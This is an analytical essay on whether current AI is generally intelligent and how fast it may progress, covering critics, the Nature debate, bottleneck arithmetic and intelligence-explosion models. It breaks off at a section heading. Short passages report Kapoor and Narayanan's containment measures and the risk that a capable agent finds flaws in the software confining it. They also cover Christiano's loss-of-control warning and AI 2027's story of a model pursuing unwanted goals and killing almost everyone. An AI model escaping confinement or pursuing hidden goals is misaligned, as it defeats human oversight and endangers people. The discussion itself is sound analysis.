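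According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that real intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and learned skills are not enough. He argues that this requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change if the agent takes a given action. An agent with a good world model can test plans internally before it acts. LeCun thinks predicting text is a poor way to get such a model because text leaves out most of what a child learns from watching and handling things. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text.

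If LeCun is right, language models have a limit that more text will not remove. But that limit would apply to one approach to AI, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying another. His argument has also become harder to apply to frontier models, because developers now train many of them on images and video as well as text, and with reinforcement learning based on the results of their actions. These models can answer many questions about what would happen if things were different. Critics can reply that answering questions about the physical world is much easier than acting in it, as the lack of useful housework robots shows.

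Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were nowhere near AGI. A month later, Hindustan Times reports, he named three shortcomings in these systems: they cannot keep learning after release, they lack coherent long-term planning and, most importantly, they are inconsistent. A model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet get elementary mathematics wrong if someone words the question in a certain way. He also proposed testing creativity by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He sets a high standard for AGI, which he thinks of as a system with the full range of the brain's cognitive abilities, whereas his own company's scheme counted ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

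Hassabis regards all of these as present gaps. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. His forecast doesn't prove that the gaps will close, and his career is building AGI. But it shows that his "nowhere near" supports the claim that current AI is narrow far more than the claim that it will stay narrow. In October, Tom's Guide still described basic logical mistakes and confident wrong answers as problems.

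Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, bases his case mainly on unreliability. He calls language models deeply flawed imitators that exploit the ELIZA effect, the tendency of users to credit a program with human abilities. R&D World also quotes his complaint that for a quarter of a century developers have promised to solve the problem next year with a little more data. Marcus does not rule out generally intelligent machines. Like LeCun, he is criticising a method, and he has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. His evidence is strongest on reliability. An error rate that hardly matters in a chatbot can ruin a long task, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, completes 100 steps only 37% of the time.

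The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more concerned with why models succeed or fail. The title of her Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, is a common name for the mixture of brilliant and baffling results. She argues that tests designed for people can mislead when given to machines, because a machine may reach the right answer by a shortcut that no person would use. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis tested this with letter puzzles such as "If 'a b c d' changes to 'a b c e', what should 'i j k l' change to?" They then tried alphabets with the letters in a different order. People still did well, but the GPT models of the time got much worse, which suggests that they had relied partly on the familiar alphabet.

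Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in a strange alphabet, not with the analogy itself, and that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles when it could run code. This explanation is plausible for that experiment, and the models it tested are all old now. Mitchell's method is still good for testing newer models. A system that understands a problem should cope with changes that leave its structure intact, so the same tests can measure reliability and at least one part of understanding. If understanding also requires conscious experience, these tests won't detect that experience.

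### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models were already generally intelligent. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and early language models general even though they could barely write.

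The best-known version appeared in *Nature* on 2 February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, argue that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They define general intelligence as having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth covers areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing well in them. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and they judge what is sufficient from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

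Much of their argument consists of removing requirements. General intelligence cannot require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It also doesn't require a human-like mind or superhuman ability. They then propose judging machines as people judge each other, by accumulating evidence from behaviour. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence:

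| Tier | Evidence | Do current models meet it, according to the essay? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people meet it either |

For the lowest tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

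The essay points out that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this, but they have good reason to. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor that reflects this pattern "general intelligence", or *g*. An olympiad medal therefore reveals a lot about a person's other abilities, but less about those of a model that can win one and still fail at elementary mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting this psychological research. The tiers would be more convincing if they measured a model's worst performance on ordinary tasks as well as its best on hard ones.

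The essay answers objections by describing a person or an imaginary being that lacks a supposed requirement for intelligence but still seems intelligent. Critics say that models have no body. The essay replies that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, Will Conner objects that Hawking, unlike a brain in a vat, had a body and pursued his own goals. He also thinks the embodiment argument is really about learning from feedback and adapting to it. Daniel Story points out that the essay begins with a definition based on almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses some human abilities as irrelevant.

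The authors concede that models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered every question accurately and never did anything else. Conner considers this argument too quick, since general intelligence may well include forming new goals in new situations. An oracle could be very skilled without choosing its own goals, so the comparison works only if general intelligence means skill and does not include choosing what to do.

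The authors answer the charge that models invent facts by noting that people have false memories and biases too. Elisa Freschi, also at Daily Nous, objects that models make kinds of mistakes that people do not. Another commenter adds that a professor can usually tell which of their own answers are shaky. That seems the better point, because people can plan around errors they know about. The authors answer the objection about the enormous amount of training data by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who took one. For Chollet, this reply misses what intelligence is. The reply supports the claim that a model has broad skills, but how fast the model acquired them matters a great deal when it meets a job with little data.

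In response to LeCun's world-model argument, the paper holds that having such a model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By that standard, current models have at least a partial one. LeCun's standard is closer to the ability to use predictions to plan and act, and good answers to questions about falling bottles are only indirect evidence of that.

### The published rejoinders

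Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* accuses the essay of redefining AGI. It argues that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that strong results on selected tests don't establish this, especially when developers train models on similar material. Agüera y Arcas makes the opposite complaint, that people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Both may be right, since different groups have moved the standard in different directions.

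The most useful evidence cited by Quattrociocchi and his co-authors is an experiment by Loru and colleagues (2025), in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues conclude that similar outputs can come from very different processes. The result also counts against the models if intelligence is judged by behaviour alone, because misplaced confidence is a fault in behaviour. This is a current weakness that developers can train and test for, though the experiment does not cover models released since.

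In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. He argues that attributing intelligence to people helps explain their behaviour because nobody fully understands how human minds produce it. Engineers built language models, he says, and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. He considers that mechanism enough to explain what the models do, so he sees no need to attribute intelligence to them. He accepts that machine intelligence is possible but wants evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully account for.

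No computer could ever meet this demand, which is also the problem with the Lovelace test. Saying that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it finds the correct answer to a new problem when many wrong answers would look just as fluent. Nor does it show that the model isn't thinking, just as describing the electrical activity in Kasparov's brain would not show that he wasn't thinking about chess. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to give a further justification.

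*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the evidence is circular. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so such text is poor evidence of thought. Salvaggio prefers to say that a model behaves "as if" it knew the law. His objection is strong against relying on the Turing test, but weaker where the result can be checked by something other than a reader's impression. He concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. No such check exists for a task such as consoling a lonely person. He wants people to take seriously the risk that many users cannot tell that AI lacks discernment, and so trust it too much.

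The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, argues that behaviour cannot define intelligence. His example is a giant table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed input. It would converse perfectly, yet only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. Such a table could not exist in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs just 20 tokens long, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

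Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because his point is conceptual, and he is right that the same behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. He adds that an inference from behaviour should use everything known about how the behaviour arose, including that engineers built the machine to produce it. That is reasonable, but it is a reason to study what models compute internally and does not by itself show that they lack intelligence. The table is unintelligent because it only retrieves replies, and nobody has shown that a language model does only that.

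### Whether general intelligence exists at all

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks both sides are arguing about something that does not exist, because neither machines nor people have general intelligence. In her view, there are many cognitive abilities, and being good at one can make a mind worse at another. Young children explore widely and consider unlikely possibilities, and in some of her experiments they were better than adults at working out an unusual causal rule. Adults are much better at using what they already know to get something done, so children and adults can't be ranked on a single scale.

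Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology that, like writing, print or libraries, gives people access to what others have worked out. She thinks asking whether such a model is intelligent is a bit like asking whether a library is. The description fits a chatbot that answers from its training text better than it fits an agent that learned partly from its own attempts and can run experiments with tools.

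*g* describes how people differ from each other. Their results on different tests are correlated, but this does not show that one general ability produces them all, so the existence of *g* does not refute her. LeCun has also argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A mind that can learn a very wide range of things can be general even if it can't do everything well.

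The *Nature* essay calls coherent the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, but sets it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. The view deserves more attention because, if Gopnik is right, people lack general intelligence too, and the claim that AI is narrow no longer distinguishes it from them. A sceptic would then have to name the specific abilities AI lacks, such as learning from experience or knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

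## The view that progress will be gradual

Many people who expect gradual change still expect AI to keep improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if laboratories keep producing much better models. Others, such as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, expect the models themselves to improve more slowly. Only Ord's prediction directly supports the claim that limits on AI's skill will persist. Kapoor and Narayanan's supports the claim that people will be slow to hand work over to AI and reorganise around it.

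By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, as a tool they can keep under control, not that AI is unimportant. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warned readers disappointed by GPT-5 that a weak release is not evidence for their view, just as a breakthrough would not be evidence against it. In May 2026 they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, since the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. But they also accepted that there is mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

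### From method to product to adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, splits the last stage in two and gives a programming example for each of the four resulting stages. The limits in the right-hand column come from the essay and the guide.

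| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the system reliable and learning what users need |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, rules and laws |

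At the product stage, a system may be able to do a task but not reliably enough for people to stop checking it, which is especially serious where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software supplier, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on doctors having already spotted the infection.

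Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of slow adaptation is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, when they had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Kapoor and Narayanan see the same difference between trying AI and reorganising work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, and AI doesn't require anyone to rebuild a factory. It can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the code that connects it to a company's records. Still, it can't change a licensing law or persuade two departments to share their data.

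Some barriers to adoption fall quickly. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. OpenAI then made GPT-5 switch to reasoning automatically, and the use of reasoning rose. That product change, though, didn't require users to change how they worked.

How fast a technology improves depends heavily on where its developers get feedback. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after only three hours of training, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Waymo's driverless cars have been in development for about twenty years because the company has had to evaluate each stage in painstaking field trials. AI research involves both kinds of feedback. A developer can find out in seconds whether new code runs faster, but may need months to find out whether a model helps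 a hospital.

Slow adoption outside the laboratories therefore need not slow progress inside them. Developers can use their own models to write code and run experiments long before most hospitals or law firms have changed anything. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the blogger technologik similarly expects the models to get better while many barriers to wider effects prove hard to remove. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the point, writing that their argument holds even if progress in methods speeds up without limit, so it can't show that AI will keep its present limits. Adoption and progress are still connected, however, because laboratories need customers or investors to pay for their chips.

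In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that their case about jobs rests on slow adoption. They say slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible and shutting it down automatically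 when it crosses a safety threshold. Their distinction between capability and power resembles the one between skill and permission, except that power also includes whatever a system can obtain without permission.

The argument is weakest here, because capability can be a means of getting power. An agent that is very good at writing software will also tend to be good at finding flaws in the software that confines it. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove checks that slow their agents down. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that people will constantly be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but they expect the safety risks to act as a natural check. That works only if people notice the risks before the harm is serious.

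They also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI tools, except in areas like chess where speed of calculation matters a great deal. In forecasting elections, for example, they think trained people are already close to the limit set by chance and the available data. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made human brains as good as possible at forecasting. They answered that human ability depends much more on tools and training than on biology. This answers Alexander's point about evolution well, but it doesn't show that adding a person to an AI forecaster will keep improving the forecast. In chess, they acknowledge, the person can now do little better than defer to the machine.

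### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and analysing results take 80 of them, and the other 20 go on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the project takes 28, so the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the limit is five times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967:

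overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

| Share of work sped up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Limit if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The arithmetic is a good argument against expecting research to speed up a thousandfold just because AI can write code a thousand times faster. It is a much weaker argument for slow progress, since a fivefold speed-up would still fit five years of research into one.

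One reply is that p can rise, because developers can automate today's bottlenecks one after another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this happening in the company's own programming. Until 2023 people wrote the code, then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited entire files. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects the process to continue until AI does AI research end to end. He says he holds this view reluctantly, but he is also a co-founder of Anthropic.

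One bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves identified disappeared quickly. In December 2024 they reported that reasoning models did poorly as agents. On their test of reproducing the results of research papers by running the published code, an agent using the reasoning model o1-mini scored 24%, while one using the ordinary model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38%. They suspected that developers had not yet trained reasoning models with feedback from tools, and thought this would be fairly easy to fix. A few months later OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model trained to use tools.

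Other bottlenecks may last much longer. Improving a model's design doesn't shorten a clinical trial in which doctors have to watch patients for two years. The formula also assumes that the kinds of work stay in the same proportions. If writing code takes almost no effort, researchers might run many small experiments instead of one large one, which would help. Or they might spend more time checking code they didn't write, which would create a new bottleneck.

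For these reasons Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same, to lead to superintelligence. They point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI and expect its role to keep growing gradually. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff. In a note to their guide, however, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

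### Ord's argument about rising costs

A developer can improve a reasoning model's results by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning before each answer, or by giving it more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two using benchmark data from OpenAI's models. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer typically took 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, a tenfold increase in computing for this training improves results only about as much as a threefold increase in computing per answer.

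Developers could manage such increases at first because they started from almost nothing. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning uses 0.1. Raising the latter a hundredfold, to 10 units, increases the total by about 10%. Another tenfold increase, to 100 units, nearly doubles the total, and the next one multiplies it by 5.5. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord estimated that roughly one tenfold increase remained before reinforcement learning used as much computing as pretraining, and that developers could manage another after that. By his measure, the two increases together would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in reasoning.

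Longer reasoning avoids this training cost, but the developer pays for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so rapid progress in 2026 does not contradict his forecast. He added that benchmarks might hide a slowdown, because many don't account for cost and reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results software can check. He also acknowledged that someone might find a new way to turn computing power into better models.

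*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* is a partly sympathetic reply from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, so an answer that is very expensive today may soon be cheap. Epoch AI also considers the data on reinforcement learning thin and thinks developers have probably made this kind of training more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. The training can also enable a model to do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of reasoning.

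The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is therefore better read as a rough estimate for one generation of models than as a law. Ord's wider point still holds, because falling prices for old capabilities don't guarantee that the next one will be affordable. Whether it is affordable depends partly on what it is worth. A participant in the discussion thread suggested that a model able to do tasks twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. For example, a client might pay far more for a finished project than for two halves that somebody still has to join.

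Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of processor clock speeds, which rose for decades until manufacturers decided in the 2000s that further increases were too expensive and mostly pointless. But computers kept improving in other ways, so the example supports Epoch AI's position almost as well as Ord's.

### Power, chips and experiments

More computing requires more chips and electricity, and chip factories and large power stations usually take years to build. Spending can't grow quickly forever either. If it started at 1% of a country's economic output and doubled every year, it would exceed all of today's output within seven years.

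These limits probably allow a lot of growth before 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers could carry out training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by then. It expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Much slower growth in computing after that would remove one of the main causes of recent progress, but it would not stop progress altogether, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it is physically possible for intelligence to use far less power than today's data centres do.

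Experiments are a more immediate constraint on automated research. Testing a new training method can mean training a model, and a run that needs a thousand chips for two weeks needs them whether a person or an AI system had the idea. A laboratory with a million AI researchers might therefore have a very long queue for its chips. Better researchers could shorten the queue by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But some methods work well in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers can't avoid large experiments entirely.

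### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the development of Tesla's self-driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said agents still lacked continual learning and the ability to use ordinary computer programs, among other things. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, and in his view each further nine, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

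The comparison with driving is fair for work in which a single mistake can kill someone. It is less convincing for programming, where an agent can run tests, find its mistake and try again. Karpathy soon changed his own assessment of coding agents. In October he had said they were little help with the unusual code he was writing. In January 2026 he reported that within weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it, though he gave no new date for AGI. Even his original forecast of a decade supports the persistence claim only for a while, since a decade is a short time for a change this large.

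### What would count against the gradual view

Rapid change in high-stakes work could refute Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but a higher benchmark score can't, because they do not predict that capabilities will stall. If hospitals, courts and banks in many countries handed over consequential decisions to AI within a few years, without the long reorganisation that electricity required, the historical comparison would have failed. Their account of human ability would also have failed if AI clearly outperformed trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Winning a debate or raising money for charity would not be enough to show that kind of persuasion, since people often give to charity willingly. Kapoor and Narayanan are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents, into a warning system for when agents become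 capable enough to transform a field. If a field changed very soon after that point, it would be strong evidence against them.

Testing the bottleneck argument requires a measure of finished research, because the amount of code written can rise enormously without a similar rise in discoveries. A laboratory with the same staff and chips could do ten years' work in one only if AI sped up at least 90% of that work. Repeated gains of that size would show that the bottlenecks were weakening.

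Ord's forecast should be easier to judge by the end of 2028. It would look wrong if models improved as fast in 2027 and 2028 as they had before, without a steep rise in the cost of each task. He expects progress to hold up best on tasks that software can easily check, so the improvement would also have to extend to work that it can't, such as planning a long project or advising a client.

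## The view that capabilities may grow faster than expected

Progress can be faster than expected in two ways. It can exceed the past trend, as when a doubling that used to take a year starts to take nine months. It can also exceed people's forecasts, even when the trend is steady. Suppose an ability doubles every six months. It goes from 1 to 4 in the first year, and someone who expects the same gain in the second year forecasts 7, but the ability reaches 16. Progress can also speed up and still fall short of forecasts that assumed it would speed up more.

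An expert's alarm about AI doesn't measure how fast AI is improving, though people sometimes treat it as evidence of acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually. By September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning deserves attention because it goes against his earlier view, but it is a judgement about danger.

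### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The main reason to expect progress to beat the trend is that AI can help build AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

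Good was too confident. His premises show that a better machine is possible, but not how much better it would be or how long it would take to design. If each machine were 1% better than the last and took twice as long to design, improvement would continue forever but soon become too slow to notice. Ord includes cases in which the gains "quickly fizzle out" among the possible results of the same process.

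Recent versions of the argument require only AI systems that do AI research, not a machine that surpasses people at everything. The most prominent is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

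The loop starts when a company trains a model that can do some of the company's research, such as writing code and running experiments. The company runs many copies at once, and they find better training methods, better data or ways to get the same answers with less computing. It uses those discoveries to make the next model, which is better at research, needs less computing to run, or both. The company can then run more copies, more capable ones, or both on the same chips, so the next round of discoveries may come sooner.

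Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. But the estimate assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, and no such model exists yet.

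Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates this software loop from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps to manufacture more of them. The software loop could be the fastest, because a company can use a new training method almost immediately, without waiting for new chip factories.

Anthropic reports that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Some observers see such changes as the early stages of Good's loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that others compare AI tools to spreadsheets, which made people more productive without setting off an explosion. Better chips have also helped engineers design better chips for decades. AI could be different because of the share of the work it takes over. A spreadsheet leaves nearly all the research to people, but if an AI system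 did all of it, every later improvement would depend on the one before.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard model of how research produces improvements, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI software:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

A is the quality of the software and E is the size of the effective research workforce. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up the work. β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

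The model assumes that once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. If software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the company can run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Doubling A then multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because the easy improvements have already been made. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

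Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows two cases, one in which each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before and one in which it takes 125% as long.

| Doubling | Its length at 80% (months) | Total time at 80% | Its length at 125% (months) | Total time at 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.6 | 21.6 | 15 | 27 |
| 3rd | 7.7 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 45.8 |
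| 5th | 4.9 | 40.3 | 29.3 | 98.5 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 53.6 | 89.4 | 399 |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times better. They take about four and a half years in the 80% case and 33 years in the 125% case. In the 80% case, the total time can never exceed 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so the model, taken literally, fits infinite progress into five years. Because that is impossible, r would have to fall below 1 at some point, as Chan and colleagues say. The model can't show how much progress would come before then.

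### What r might be

Chan and colleagues rely on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests acceleration. The 90% intervals were roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing needed for training. They find that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

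This result is sensitive to the value of λ. The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make research go 2.6 times faster, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's observation that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce instead raised the pace by about 40% and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months. That would still be a very large change, but governments would have more than two extra years to respond.

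In the historical data, software improved while companies were also using far more computing power, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have depended on the extra computing power. In that case, the estimates of r are too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and in the tools that models use, which could make r too low.

Chan and colleagues also take seriously the bottlenecks that Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. They don't know whether experiments must grow this way, and say only more data will settle it. Training itself can take three months or more, which is longer than any doubling from the eighth onwards would take in the 80% case above.

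Ord considers this delay, the time to go once around the loop, a neglected part of the problem. He finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress could still be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, each generation might always take three months but bring a bigger improvement than the last. Ord's finding therefore makes a literal explosion less likely but doesn't rule out a very large acceleration.

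Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to a software-driven explosion fits the existing evidence, but that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one. Because this is a claim about what could happen, signing it doesn't commit anyone to an early date. In June 2026 Hinton told Fortune (2026) that AI would close the gap with Einstein "maybe not in the next few years", but probably within 20.

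### The story in "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. It illustrates the loop with a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain's coding agents make its research on algorithms 50% faster than it would be without AI. By January 2027, a new model makes it three times as fast. In March, the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person, but research is still only four times as fast, because programming is only part of the work. In September, a model that is also better than people at research raises the speed-up to about 50 times, and computing power becomes the main constraint.

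By this point the staff can barely follow the work, and they find evidence that the model is not pursuing the goals they wanted. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read.

The scenario includes the bottlenecks that Amdahl's law describes, but it assumes that better models will remove them one after another, first in programming and then in deciding which experiments are worth running. Choices of experiments are much harder to check than code, since a promising research idea may take months to prove wrong.

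The forecast of when the superhuman programmer would arrive was based on extrapolating the length of the tasks that AI could complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would then take no more than ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, all of them finish within 50 months, whether the tasks at the start take a person a minute or a day. The assumed speedup therefore almost determines the date by itself, and in 2025 there was little data to support it.

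*AI 2027* says that its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. A later explanation said that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Each event added to a scenario makes the whole sequence less likely, even though the detail can easily make it seem more probable. The general mechanism could still be right even if the dates given for OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, are wrong.

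### Amodei's case for slowing down

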